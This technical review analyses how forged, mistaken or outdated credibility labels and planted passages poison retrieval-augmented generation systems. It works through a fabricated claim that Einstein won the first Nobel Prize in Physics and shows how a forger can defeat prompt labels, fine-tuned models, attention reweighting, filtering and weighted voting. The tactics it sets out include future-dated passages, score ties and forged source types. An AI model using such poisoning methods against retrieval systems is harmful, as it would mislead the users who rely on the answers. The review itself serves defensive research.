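# Forged authority and wrong credibility labels in retrieval-augmented generation

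## Where credibility signals come from and who can alter them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives documents fetched for a question and answers from them. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity among the services that work this way. A model working alone has no knowledge past the date of its training data, and it sometimes states false things with confidence. RAG makes up for these weaknesses, but the answers then depend on whatever the documents contain. Because documents differ in reliability, some systems attach a credibility label to each one, a level or score for how far the model should trust it, and developers prompt or train the model to weigh the text accordingly. These labels can be mistaken, forged or out of date, so a false document can reach the model marked as credible.

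### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, an operator collects documents from the web, Wikipedia or a company's own files, and cuts them into passages. Each passage is stored in an index with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the retriever turns it into the same kind of embedding, measures its similarity to the stored passages and returns the k closest, often between three and twenty. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write this step as R(q, D) = Top_k({σ(E(q), E(D_i))}), where q is the question, D the collection, E the encoder that produces the embeddings and σ the similarity measure. Software then joins the question, the passages and an instruction into one input, and the model writes its answer.

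None of these steps measures whether a text is true. A clinical guideline and a machine-written health post on the same subject can have nearly the same embedding, in which case the retriever scores them about equally.

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, formally contrast a system that ignores reliability with one that uses it. An ordinary RAG model computes y = LM([x, D]), where the language model LM takes the question x joined to the retrieved passages D and produces the answer y. A credibility-aware model computes y = LM([x, {[c_i, d_i]}]), where each passage d_i has its own label c_i. In their system the label is plain text, "High credibility of text:" or the medium or low equivalent, placed in front of the passage. They chose three levels over a finer scale because coarse levels are easier for a model to use and less sensitive to small errors. When they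 tried scores from 0 to 9 instead, accuracy fell in most of their tests.

Credibility labels can also reach a model without going through the prompt. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses numerical scores to reduce the attention that parts of the model pay to doubtful passages. Deng and colleagues, like Pan and colleagues, studied mainly how a model uses a label it already has. Deng and colleagues assume that good scores are available, and Pan and colleagues list label assignment as a limitation of their work.

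### Three carriers of credibility

A pipeline can take a document's credibility label from facts it has recorded about the document, from claims written inside the document, or from the output of a program that reads and rates it.

**Source metadata** includes a source's publisher, web address, date and type. The simplest way to use it is a lookup table that gives each type of source a weight. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) gave peer-reviewed articles a weight of 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50, user-generated posts 0.40 and AI-generated text 0.30. They multiplied each passage's similarity score by its weight before selecting which passages to give the model. They based the weights on their own assumptions about health information and did not check them against any independent measure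 of credibility.

These fields come from several sources. The crawler records the address and download time, the publisher supplies the byline and stated date, and the operator or a script decides whether a site counts as "government" or "blog". Anyone with write access to the record can change them, and the storage software may not prevent it. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) notes that a retrieval library such as FAISS does not track who owns a document or who may write to it, so the surrounding system has to control access. Image collections often leave descriptive fields open to editing on purpose. In *Hidden in the Metadata*, Edemacu and Shokri (2026) attacked systems that retrieve images with their captions, and they changed only the captions. In the worst case, the model's answer came from the planted caption for 91% of the questions. Those captions served as evidence for the answer, so the figure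 does not measure the effect of a forged credibility rating, although forging one would require the same access. A credibility-aware model cannot detect such a forgery because it receives only the label or a reordered set of passages, not the underlying record.

**In-text authority claims** are statements inside a passage that it comes from, or is backed by, a respected source, such as a journal citation, a newsroom dateline, or "according to the health ministry". Whoever writes the passage writes these claims, so anyone who can publish can make them. Deng and colleagues made their false test passages by instructing GPT-3.5 to support a wrong answer in the form of CNN news. Tran and colleagues describe an attack, AuthChain, that builds authority signals into the planted document. Such claims are part of the text, so they don't need the pipeline's approval. Whether the model can distinguish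 them from labels that the system assigned depends on how the system delivers its labels. If both are words in one input, there is little to distinguish them, because a writer can type "High credibility of text:" as easily as Pan and colleagues' software can.

**Inferred scores** come from a credibility scorer, a trained classifier or prompted language model that reads passages and labels them. Deng and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to rate each passage's authenticity from 0 to 10 using its internal knowledge. Its ratings separated fabricated passages from Wikipedia ones with an area under the curve of 0.801, which means it would rate a random Wikipedia passage above a random fabricated one about four times in five. That was a model of early 2024, and a current one would probably have more knowledge. But a scorer that relies on internal knowledge is weakest on recent or obscure facts, which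 are the ones people use retrieval for. Because the scorer reads only the passage, whoever writes the passage can influence the score without breaking into any system. The answering model then receives the score without the reasoning behind it.

Real labels can mix these ingredients. In the benchmark of Pan and colleagues the retriever first grades a passage's relevance R as low, medium or high, which can be counted as 1, 2 and 3. The age T of the document then lowers the grade, and the final label is the lower of the result and the source's reliability S:

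Cred = min(max(R − floor(T / threshold), 1), S)

A highly relevant news item drops from 3 to 1 if it is two and a half times as old as the threshold, regardless of who published it. Taking the minimum of the component scores is a sensible precaution because a forger must then get every component right. For the general-knowledge questions, however, the labels depend only on relevance, so a passage could earn the top label just by matching the question. The prompt still describes the score to the model as indicating "relevance and accuracy".

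A model may not catch a bad label by comparing the passage with what it already knows. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) reports a test of a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on questions about well-known subjects. With no passages, the model answered correctly in 83.7% of runs. When it was given three true but irrelevant passages and told to answer only from the context, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. The instruction was meant to keep the model faithful to its sources, but it also stopped the model from using the knowledge it could have checked them against. The test covered only one small model and 37 distinct questions, and the instruction was strict. Deng and colleagues let their models use "the given information or your internal knowledge", which at least leaves the check possible.

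### How a label comes to be wrong

A credibility label is wrong when it does not match the passage's reliability, which can happen without malice. A scorer may misrate passages on an unfamiliar topic, a script may file a blog under news, or a retriever's similarity scores may be used as a measure of quality. Pan and colleagues measured the effect of such errors on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.340 with labels from the retriever. It scored 0.626 when the researchers labeled the passages containing the needed evidence as high credibility and the rest as low, so poor labels accounted for much of the model's apparent weakness.

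Forgery is deliberate, so it produces wrong credibility labels at a different rate and in different places than error does. Honest mistakes are spread across many topics, whereas a forger chooses the question and the false answer, and can keep trying until that answer gets a high credibility label.

The third kind of wrong label is the outdated rating, which was right when someone assigned it but no longer is. This can happen when a journal changes owners, or when a newspaper closes and a stranger buys its web address. Outdated ratings are easy to confuse with outdated documents, and a system can guard against one but miss the other. The formula above, for example, lowers the label of an old article but has no term for the age of the rating S.

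### Two kinds of attacker

The weaker attacker can add documents to the collection but cannot read or delete existing ones, which Tran and colleagues call insert-only access. Zou and colleagues list ways to add documents, including editing Wikipedia, posting fake news and running a website that a crawler will visit. They cite an earlier, conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. *ToxicRAG* (2026) limits the attacker to one added document per target question and leaves open whether a given deployment would accept it.

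This attacker controls the text, including its claims of authority and everything else the scorer reads, but cannot change the operator's table of source ratings. The table can still fail when a trusted site accepts contributions from the public. In one test setting, *ReliableRAG* (2026) gives documents from Wikipedia a fixed credibility score of 10 and planted falsehoods a 1. The setting is deliberately ideal, and its labels are correct by construction. If an operator applied the same rule to live pages, a false edit to Wikipedia would receive a 10 without the attacker forging any metadata.

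The stronger attacker can also alter the index, its metadata, or the passages on their way to the model. Some company insiders have this access, and so do intruders who have compromised the right component. Fasolino studied changes made after retrieval, through a compromised cache, a document store edited in place, or the software that formats passages for the prompt. Among questions the model had answered correctly on clean text, it failed on 35.7% when one of the three passages carried a false edit and on 72.0% when all three did. Many of those failures were refusals to answer rather than repetitions of the falsehood. Fasolino changed only the text, but if a system writes its labels into the prompt, an intruder at that point could rewrite them too, marking the true passages down as well as the false one up. An outsider who can only publish cannot do this directly.

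Published research on attacks focuses mostly on planted content. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 64 papers on attacks and found that 42 mainly concern poisoning the stored knowledge before retrieval. Of the 56 papers on defences, four mainly address the integrity and origin of that knowledge.

### The first Nobel Prize in Physics

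Suppose a user asks who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, and the system retrieves five passages. Four name Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, who won it in 1901 for discovering X-rays, and one names Albert Einstein. The question comes from the scorer prompt of Deng and colleagues, which contains a fabricated report that "newly uncovered documents" show Einstein was the first recipient, honoured in 1921 for relativity. Einstein did receive the 1921 prize, but for his work on the photoelectric effect.

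*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) holds that the attack of Zou and colleagues succeeds only when false texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved, which suggests that one false passage against four correct ones would fail. However, Deng and colleagues found that adding one fabricated passage to four from Wikipedia cut the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, from 64.3% to 36.8%, with no labels involved. They chose the four Wikipedia passages as the closest matches to the question, and nobody had checked that each contained the right answer. In the Nobel case, all four passages do name Röntgen, so a label that favours Einstein has a real majority to overcome.

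If labels are based on relevance, the false passage can get the highest one even when no one tampers with them, because it repeats the question almost word for word. A biography of Röntgen may spend most of its length on X-rays and mention the prize only once, so the retriever grades the passage naming Einstein "high" and the Röntgen biography "medium".

An attacker who can only publish would work on the scorer. He gives the Einstein story a newsroom dateline and a reference to the Nobel Committee's archive, and a scorer that rewards such marks returns a 9. (The scorer of Deng and colleagues should resist this particular story, because their prompt includes it as a worked example with a score of 0.)

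An attacker with access to the metadata can change the passage's source type from user-generated to peer-reviewed without altering the text. Under Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's weights, this raises the score of a passage with a similarity of 0.80 from 0.32 to 0.76, while an equally similar passage about Röntgen from an established newspaper stays at 0.60. They acknowledge that an adversary who knows the scheme could assign a reliable source type to misleading content and escape the penalty entirely.

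A credibility label can become wrong over time without anyone forging it. The operator rated a popular science magazine "high" some years ago. The magazine later folded, and the new owner of its web address ran the Einstein story to attract visitors. The address in the record is correct and the text contains no false claim about its origin, but the rating was given to a magazine that no longer exists.

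If the system passes only the label and the text to the model, the model gets none of these histories. It gets "high" in front of Einstein and a lower label in front of Röntgen, and anyone trying to find the fault has to check the steps before the model.

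## What a wrong credibility label does inside the system

The damage from a forged label depends on how the system uses labels. It can print them in the prompt, train a model to follow them, use them to reduce the attention a passage gets, delete passages that score too low, or use them to weight votes. Each design can receive the same five passages, four naming Röntgen and one naming Einstein, with a forged label that favours the Einstein passage.

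### A label in the prompt

The simplest design puts the label next to the passage in the model's input. Deng and colleagues tested a version in which they gave each passage a truthfulness score from 0 to 10, told the model that a higher score means greater credibility, and instructed it to combine the passages with their scores when answering. The passages stay in the input unchanged, so a wrong label alters only a few characters of text, and no rule sets how much they affect the answer.

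Models without special training gave credibility labels uneven weight. When Pan and colleagues put relevance-based labels in front of the passages, LLaMA-2-7B's score rose from 0.280 to 0.376 on one set of questions that require several documents (HotpotQA) and fell from 0.312 to 0.176 on another (2WikiMHQA). Errors in the labels may explain some of this inconsistency. Deng and colleagues ruled out such errors by giving every Wikipedia passage a 10 and the single fabricated passage a 1. On the TriviaQA quiz questions, these correct labels lowered Llama 2 13B's accuracy from 28.0% to 23.1% and raised that of the newer Llama 3 8B from 36.8% to 53.5%. Both models are now old. Current ones probably follow instructions to use credibility labels more closely, which would increase the influence of both correct and forged labels.

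The wording of the instruction matters too. When Pan and colleagues told ChatGPT to analyse the content and credibility of each document before answering, its score on news questions whose answers change over time rose from 0.673 to 0.806. Step-by-step reasoning may have produced part of that gain even without the labels.

In the Nobel case, the model's input includes the full text of all five passages, four of which agree. The model may answer "Röntgen" despite the forged label, but nobody can calculate in advance whether it will.

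### Fine-tuning on labelled passages

Because untrained models used credibility labels poorly, Pan and colleagues trained models to use them, a method they call Credibility-aware Generation (CAG). They started from existing sets of questions, documents and answers. A retriever scored how well whole documents and single sentences matched each question, and the researchers turned the scores into labels of high, medium or low. They then gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled passages and the correct answer, and had it explain how the passages and their labels led to that answer. These explanations replaced the original answers in the training data. They report about 15,000 training examples.

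In the last step they trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to reproduce the explanations, by minimising this loss:

L = −Σ log p(y_i | [x, {[c_j, d_j]}], y_<i)

Here x is the question, d_j a passage, c_j its label, and y_i the i-th token (a word or part of a word) of the explanation. The loss falls when the model predicts the explanation well from the labelled input, but it has no term for whether a label is right. The training data must have included some unhelpful passages with high labels, because the retriever made mistakes. But Pan and colleagues describe no training examples in which a fluent but false passage has a high label and the explanation rejects it. With good labels their models scored higher than the untrained ones, and a forger would exploit the same reliance on labels that produced this gain.

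When the trained model answers a question, it receives labels from the formula given earlier, which has two steps:

rt_score = max(R − floor(T / threshold), 1)

Cred = min(rt_score, S)

Suppose the Einstein story repeats the question closely, so its relevance grade R is 3. But its age T is two and a half times the threshold, and the reliability S of its source has the lowest rating.

| What the forger changes | rt_score | S | Final label |
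|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 (low) |
| Only the date, to today's | 3 | 1 | 1 (low) |
| Only the source rating | 1 | 3 | 1 (low) |
| The date and the source rating | 3 | 3 | 3 (high) |

Under the minimum rule, the forger must raise every component that is low, and some are easier to raise than others. Anyone who writes the passage can get a high relevance grade, and a publisher can often state a new date. Raising the source rating, S, requires access to the operator's records or a page on a site that already has a good rating, so a system that leaves out S loses most of the rule's protection.

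The same rule makes it easy to lower the score of a true passage. An intruder can drop a Röntgen passage from 3 to 1 by lowering only one component, either by listing the publisher as unreliable or by moving the date back two thresholds.

An error in the age threshold affects all the passages at once. Pan and colleagues had a language model choose how long news about each question stays current, from one week to six months, and took the majority of three runs. They applied the age penalty to news questions, where it makes sense. If an operator applied it to every question, it would produce wrong labels in the Nobel case even without a forgery. Even with the longest threshold, a year-old encyclopedia article on Röntgen would lose two grades and end at "low", while an Einstein story from last week would keep its relevance grade of 3.

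An implementation has another weakness if it subtracts the publication date from the question date without checking the sign. A passage dated slightly in the future then has a negative age. The floor of −0.1 is −1, so the formula adds a grade instead of subtracting one, and a passage of medium relevance becomes high, with only S left to limit it.

CAG models give explanations with their answers that users can inspect. In the Nobel case, the explanation would probably name the Einstein passage and cite its high credibility as a reason to trust it. A reader who knows the subject might notice the error, but one who doesn't would see the forged label presented as evidence.

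### Reweighting attention

CrAM, a method by Deng and colleagues, works inside the language model, which has many attention heads (1,024 in Llama 3 8B). As the model processes a token, each head distributes weights that add up to one over the tokens up to that point. A token with more weight has more influence on what comes next. CrAM multiplies each weight by the credibility of the passage its token comes from.

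It first rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, a step known as min-max normalisation. For a token in passage i with score s_i, the multiplier is

s̄ = (s_i − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

where s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest scores among the retrieved passages. Tokens outside the passages, such as those of the question, get a multiplier of 1. For row k of the attention weights A in head h, CrAM then computes

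(A_h)*_k = Norm((A_h)_k ⊙ s̄)

The operator ⊙ multiplies each weight by its token's multiplier, and Norm divides the results by their sum so that they add up to one again.

Suppose a credibility scorer gives each of the four Röntgen passages an 8 and the Einstein passage a 10. On the original scale, it has rated all five as credible, with an error of a few points. The multiplier is (8 − 8) / (10 − 8) = 0 for each Röntgen passage and (10 − 8) / (10 − 8) = 1 for the Einstein passage. Suppose also that an attention head originally gave 15% of its attention to each passage and 25% to the question and instructions. With these multipliers, the four true passages get no attention, and the Einstein passage's share rises to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.25) = 37.5%.

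So a small scoring error is enough to suppress a passage completely in every head that CrAM modifies. Scores of 8.0 and 8.1 would produce the same multipliers as scores of 0 and 10, because the formula keeps only the order of two values. Gaps of a point or two are not unusual for a scorer that rates passages from memory, as the GPT-3.5 scorer of Deng and colleagues did.

A passage's multiplier also depends on what else the retriever returned. Adding a sixth passage with a score of 0 would raise the multiplier for the four good Röntgen passages to (8 − 0) / 10 = 0.8. The lowest-scoring passage always gets a multiplier of 0, however good it is. Even without an attack, five true passages with scores of 7, 8, 8, 9 and 10 get multipliers of 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.67 and 1.

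When all the scores are equal, the formula divides zero by zero, so its result is undefined. Ties will be common in systems that rate passages by source, since five passages from one site all get the same score. The programmer has to add a rule for this case, and the natural choice is to set every multiplier to 1, which turns the system back into an ordinary RAG model. A forger who cannot outscore the true passages can therefore reasonably settle for a tie.

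The suppression covers only selected heads, because modifying all of them lowered accuracy. To choose the heads, Deng and colleagues took 100 questions, each with one fabricated passage among the retrieved ones, and measured the probability P_0 that the model gives the false answer. They then set the fabricated passage's multiplier to 0 in a single head, left the others at 1, and measured the probability again as P_1. The difference, IE = P_0 − P_1, is that head's contribution to the false answer. They ranked the heads by their average IE over the questions and used another 100 questions to decide how many of the top heads to modify.

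Text about Röntgen can therefore still influence the answer through the remaining heads, and the model may still answer correctly. But fabricated passages had the most influence on false answers through the selected heads. When the scores are reversed, text about Röntgen loses its influence through those heads, while text about Einstein keeps it. The selection procedure used only correct scores, so its results don't show what happens when the scores are wrong.

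Wrong labels can also affect other methods, such as *CrEst* (2025), that redistribute attention among tokens according to the estimated credibility of their source document. *ReliableRAG* criticises CrAM for scoring whole documents, which is too coarse when a mostly accurate text contains one false sentence. CrAM gives that sentence the same multiplier as the accurate ones around it.

The prompt does not change, so if the system lists its sources, all five still appear. A user who opened them would find that four contradict the answer, but not why the model relied on the fifth.

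### Removal below a threshold

A system can also delete every passage that scores below a cut-off and pass the rest to the model without labels. With scores of 8 and 10 and a cut-off of 5, all five passages remain, so the scorer's error has no effect and the model works as an ordinary RAG model with one false passage among five. With a cut-off of 9, only the Einstein passage remains. A scoring error matters here only if it moves a passage across the cut-off, but a deleted passage can't influence the answer through any attention head.

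Removing low-scoring passages works fairly well when most of the scores are right. Using GPT-3.5's imperfect ratings, Deng and colleagues raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA from 36.8% to 57.7% this way, while writing the same ratings into the prompt raised it to 49.5%. Pan and colleagues found that deleting low-credibility passages, rather than keeping and labelling them, lowered ChatGPT's score on six of their seven question sets, for example from 0.402 to 0.323 on 2WikiMHQA. If a question requires two documents and a mistaken label removes one, the remaining documents can't answer it. The exception was the set of news questions with outdated articles among the documents, where deletion helped all seven comparison models.

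Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon use a softer form of removal. Their system fetches three times as many passages as it needs, reranks them with the source-type weights and keeps the top five. They planted ten misleading documents in a collection of 120. All ten had low-weight source types, which is the easy case for this defence. Even so, the planted share of the top five fell only from 32% to 28% on average, and it rose for two of the ten questions. Ten questions are too few to measure the effect precisely, but in this test low labels alone did not keep the planted documents out.

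In this scheme a missing label can do as much harm as a forged one. A peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of 0.85 but no recorded source type gets the "unknown" weight of 0.35, which brings its final score to just under 0.30. A blog post with a similarity of 0.60 gets a final score of 0.30 and takes its place.

Two optional features of the design let errors spread from one document to others. One adjusts a passage's weight using its three nearest neighbours in the index. It multiplies each neighbour's weight by its similarity to the passage, then adds a tenth of the total to the passage's weight. A false passage labelled correctly as AI-generated, with a weight of 0.30, rises to about 0.56 if its neighbours are three peer-reviewed papers with a similarity of 0.9. The other feature changes the weight of a whole source type after each query. In the simulation of Koganti and Garrido-Lestache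 Belinchon, a document known to be planted lowers the weight of its type by 0.025. If a forger had filed the document under "government", catching it would reduce the weight of every honest government page.

*ReliableRAG* filters individual facts. A language model breaks each document into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as "first Nobel Prize in Physics; winner; Wilhelm Röntgen", and a second model rates how credible each triple is. The system combines this rating with relevance and keeps the top K triples. It can therefore drop a false sentence and keep the rest of the document, which is an advantage over scoring whole documents. But the second model rates the triples before any question arrives, so a wrong rating applies to every later question until someone recomputes it.

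*ReliableRAG* also answers in steps and adds the triples it has chosen to the next search. Suppose the user asks where the first winner of the physics prize was born. If the false triple about Einstein survives the first step, the second search looks for Einstein's birthplace and finds Ulm, which is correct for Einstein. Every piece of evidence after the first error is then genuine. (The system does keep several chains of reasoning in parallel, so a chain that starts from Röntgen may still win.)

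Removing sources gives the user very little sign that anything is missing. With a cut-off of 9, the user sees the answer "Einstein" and one source that supports it, but not the four that disagree.

### Weighted voting

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a voting design. The system divides the collection by source and retrieves three documents from each, and the model answers from one source at a time. If a source's documents do not support the answer, a filter replaces it with "I don't know". The filter does not catch a false answer taken from a planted document, because that document supports it. The system then groups answers that mean the same thing and picks the group with the largest total weight.

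The best weight for each vote is a known result under strict conditions. There must be two possible answers, equally likely at the outset, and the sources must err independently of one another at known rates. As Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, explain, Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that the rule with the fewest errors then gives a source that is right with probability p the weight

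w = ln(p / (1 − p))

This weight is the natural logarithm of the odds that the source is right. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives the same weights for questions with two outcomes.

Suppose that sources with a "high" label are right 90% of the time and those with a "low" label 60% of the time. These rates are illustrative and do not come from any measurement. A high source then weighs ln 9 = 2.20 and a low one ln 1.5 = 0.41. If the Einstein passage has a forged "high" and the honest passages about Röntgen are all "low", the count goes as follows:

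| Honest "low" passages for Röntgen | Their total weight | Weight of one forged "high" | Winner | Probability of Einstein implied by the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.62 | 2.20 | Einstein | 64% |
| 5 | 2.03 | 2.20 | Einstein | 54% |
| 6 | 2.43 | 2.20 | Röntgen | 44% |

One forged label outweighs four or five honest passages but not six. It would not outweigh even four if one of them had an honest "high", because the true side would then weigh 3.41. The forger's best targets are therefore questions that no highly rated source has written about.

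If the site behind the Einstein story is right only 10% of the time, its proper weight is ln(1/9) = −2.20, and its support for Einstein should count as evidence against him. The forged label then shifts the tally by 4.39, which is more than the label's own weight. The shift also grows with the reliability the operator assigns to the top label. At 99%, a source labeled high has a weight of 4.60, more than eleven low ones combined, and at 100% its weight is infinite.

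Other weighting rules give a forged label less power. Berend and Kontorovich consider the weight p − 1/2 for cases where the operator has little data on each source. A high-credibility source then weighs 0.4 and a low-credibility one 0.1, so four honest low-credibility passages tie with a forged high-credibility one and five defeat it. Hwang and colleagues use N·p − 1, where p is the estimated reliability and N the number of sources. With five sources the weights are 3.5 and 2.0, so two honest low-credibility sources outvote a forged high-credibility one. A real expert also loses influence under these rules, but an operator who expects forged labels has good reason to accept that loss. Berend and Kontorovich note that the p − 1/2 rule cannot exploit a single highly competent expert the way the log-odds rule does.

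To save computation, Hwang and colleagues' system goes down the list of sources from the most reliable, stops once it has four that contain relevant information, and lets only those four vote. A source with a forged "high" is near the top, so it will usually be one of the four. If the other three are low sources, log-odds weights would give 2.20 for Einstein against 1.22 for Röntgen, and further honest sources could not change the outcome because the system never queries them. With the weights that Hwang and colleagues actually use, Röntgen still wins, by 6.0 to 3.5.

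The calculation leans heavily on independence. Six sites that reprint one article amount to roughly one vote, whichever side they are on.

### The same error in five designs

The comparison covers a small labeling error and a large one. In the small error, each Röntgen passage gets a score of 8 and the Einstein passage gets 10. In the large error, the Röntgen passages get the label "low" and the Einstein passage gets "high". The voting row uses log-odds weights.

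| Design | Small error (8 against 10) | Large error (low against high) | What the user could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label in the prompt | No fixed effect | No fixed effect, probably larger in models that follow labels closely | The labels, if the system displays them |
| CAG | None if 8 and 10 both count as "high" | Training pulls the answer towards Einstein | An explanation that relies on the forged label |
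| CrAM | Röntgen multiplied by 0 in the selected heads | The same | Four listed sources that contradict the answer |
| Removal | None with a cut-off of 8 or lower; only Einstein left with a cut-off of 9 | Only Einstein left if the cut-off removes "low" | A single source and no disagreement |
| Weighted voting | Röntgen wins if 8 means 80% and 10 means 99% | Einstein wins by 2.20 to 1.62 | A fairly close count, if the system displays it |

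CrAM reacts most strongly to the small error because it treats a gap of two points like a gap of ten. CAG has only three levels, so the error has no effect unless it crosses the boundary between two of them. Removal is likewise unaffected unless the error crosses its cut-off. The result of the vote depends on how the operator converts scores into probabilities. Four passages at 80% have a combined weight of 5.55, which exceeds the 4.60 of one passage at 99%. But if a score of 10 means certainty, the Einstein passage outweighs any number of honest passages. Capping the top weight prevents this with almost no downside.

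For the large error, removal has the most severe effect, because the model gets no text about Röntgen and would have to contradict its only source from memory. CrAM leaves the unselected attention heads unchanged, and the prompt-based designs keep the full text. Of the five designs, only voting lets an operator calculate beforehand how many honest passages it takes to defeat a forged label.

Users could notice more if these systems showed them more than they usually do. The voting system of Hwang and colleagues returns one answer from the winning group, so a result of 2.20 to 1.62 looks the same as a unanimous one unless the operator also publishes the count. If a system removes passages instead, a user could find out that four sources had named Röntgen only if the operator listed the deleted passages and their scores.

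## How ordinary models respond to forged source names and citations

An ordinary RAG model receives no credibility labels, but its input usually contains source names. Many pipelines print a publisher or web address above each passage, and the passages themselves cite agencies and journals. If a name alone changes the answer, a forger can exploit that even without labels, and any harm from labels is additional. Several studies from 2026 measured the effect of names and found it clearest when two passages contradicted each other and the model knew nothing about the subject. The effect was less consistent when a citation was attached to a single claim, and in some models an invented citation made a false claim less convincing.

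### Two versions of one fact

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models (models with public parameters) from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, released in 2024 and early 2025. They used fictional people, buildings, companies and products so that the models could not answer from memory. Each test paired two tables about the same entity that differed in one detail. For example, one table might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987.

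They built 7,440 of these pairs and credited the tables to invented sources of four types: government agencies (such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights"), newspapers, social media users and private individuals. The model had to choose answer A or B, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each letter. They then computed a source preference:

SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

Here C is the prompt with both tables and no sources, and C′ is the same prompt with a source for each table. As a hypothetical example, if a model gives A a probability of 50% without sources, and 62% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. "Preference" here means only this shift in probability.

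Many of the models strongly favoured either the first or the second table shown, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders. A model that always picked the first table would score zero, which would hide any preference for government sources. The measured preferences are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 ranked government and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. The combined ranking put government first and newspapers second.

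Models also favoured newspapers listed with a large circulation and social media accounts listed with many followers. When the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an "Article ID", the preference disappeared, so the models were not simply reacting to a large number. Academic titles, age and gender made little difference.

The original instruction told them that the tables came from sources, which may have drawn the models' attention to the source names. When Schuster and colleagues removed that hint, almost all the models still favoured tables attributed to institutions over tables with no source, though less strongly, and naming an individual as the source had mixed effects. The prompt without the hint is probably closer to one used in a deployed RAG system.

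The researchers also added the option "Can't be answered", which is arguably the right response to two equally plausible tables. Most models rarely used it. Llama 3.1 8B gave it a probability of 1.8% when the tables had sources, but Qwen2.5 14B gave it 55.9%. The ranking of sources stayed the same in 11 of the 13 models.

Asking a model which source is more credible does not always show how it treats those sources. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model preferred the same source when asked directly as it did in its behaviour, and the preference was stronger when asked. But in 38 comparisons, it named one source as more credible and favoured the other when it had to settle a conflict.

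### Repetition outweighs the name

Schuster and colleagues then gave the less favoured side more support. They set one table from a government agency against social media users who agreed with each other, in three arrangements:

| Social media side | Average change in preference | Side favoured afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two different users | 33.90 points | Social media |
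| One table that names two users | 6.17 points | Government |
| The same table twice, from the same user | 30.04 points | Social media |

A claim from a second source should count for more than a repetition of the first source's claim. In these models, repetition alone produced nearly all of the effect, and attributing the repeated claim to a different user added less than four points. Repeating a table that had no source also mostly overcame the models' preference for sourced information.

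In the Nobel example, this tendency favors the true answer, because only one passage, with a forged government name, supports Einstein, while four support Röntgen. The effect may be smaller than in the table, because the researchers repeated identical tables, whereas four articles about Röntgen would share a fact but not their wording. The forger can also use repetition by publishing the Einstein story at several addresses.

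A model can get a question wrong that it otherwise answers reliably if other sources agree on a wrong answer. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. For each question, they showed the model the same wrong answer repeated in responses falsely attributed to other AI agents. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

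An instruction to assess the sources and disregard "simple repetition" weakened the effect in the tests of Schuster and colleagues, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking. They therefore fine-tuned one of their smallest models, Gemma 3 4B. The original model served as a fixed teacher, and a copy, the student, learned to give the same answers whether or not a table appeared twice. Training minimised this loss, with λ set to 0.2:

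L = λ · D_KL(f_t(C′_U) ∥ f_s(C′_U)) + (1 − λ) · D_KL(f_t(C′_U) ∥ f_s(C′_R))

The functions f_t and f_s give the answer probabilities of the teacher and the student. C′_U is a prompt without repetition, C′_R is the same prompt with one table repeated, and D_KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student close to the teacher on ordinary prompts. The second term has four times the weight and penalises the student if its answer to the prompt with repetition differs from the teacher's answer to the prompt without it.

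The training data used newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media users, so the student could not simply memorise source types. The reported results reflect the combined effect of fine-tuning and an added prompt about credibility.

| Conflict | Preference for government, before → after | Change caused by repetition, before → after |
|---|---|---|
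| Government against no source | 29.6 → 21.5 points | 45.9 → 9.55 points |
| Government against social media | 3.4 → 9.1 points | 33.2 → 7.2 points |

When the government table conflicted with an unsourced one, training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. Subtracting the columns shows that repeating the unsourced table put it about 16 points ahead before training, while after training the government table stayed about 12 points ahead. Against a repeated social media table, the government table's lead after training was only about 2 points, and a third copy of the social media table might well remove it.

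The remedy works against a forger who relies on copies but not against one who uses a false agency name, because the student keeps the teacher's preference for government sources and applies it to forged and real names alike. The training may also help this second forger by reducing the weight of honest repetition. After training, the effect of two users agreeing in separate tables was closer to that of two users named above one table. Four honest passages about Röntgen might therefore offer less protection against one forged government archive, though nobody has tested this.

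Schuster and colleagues point out that deleting duplicates would solve the problem in their simple setting. Real collections are harder to clean because a copied error and an independent confirmation can look alike.

### Invented citations on single claims

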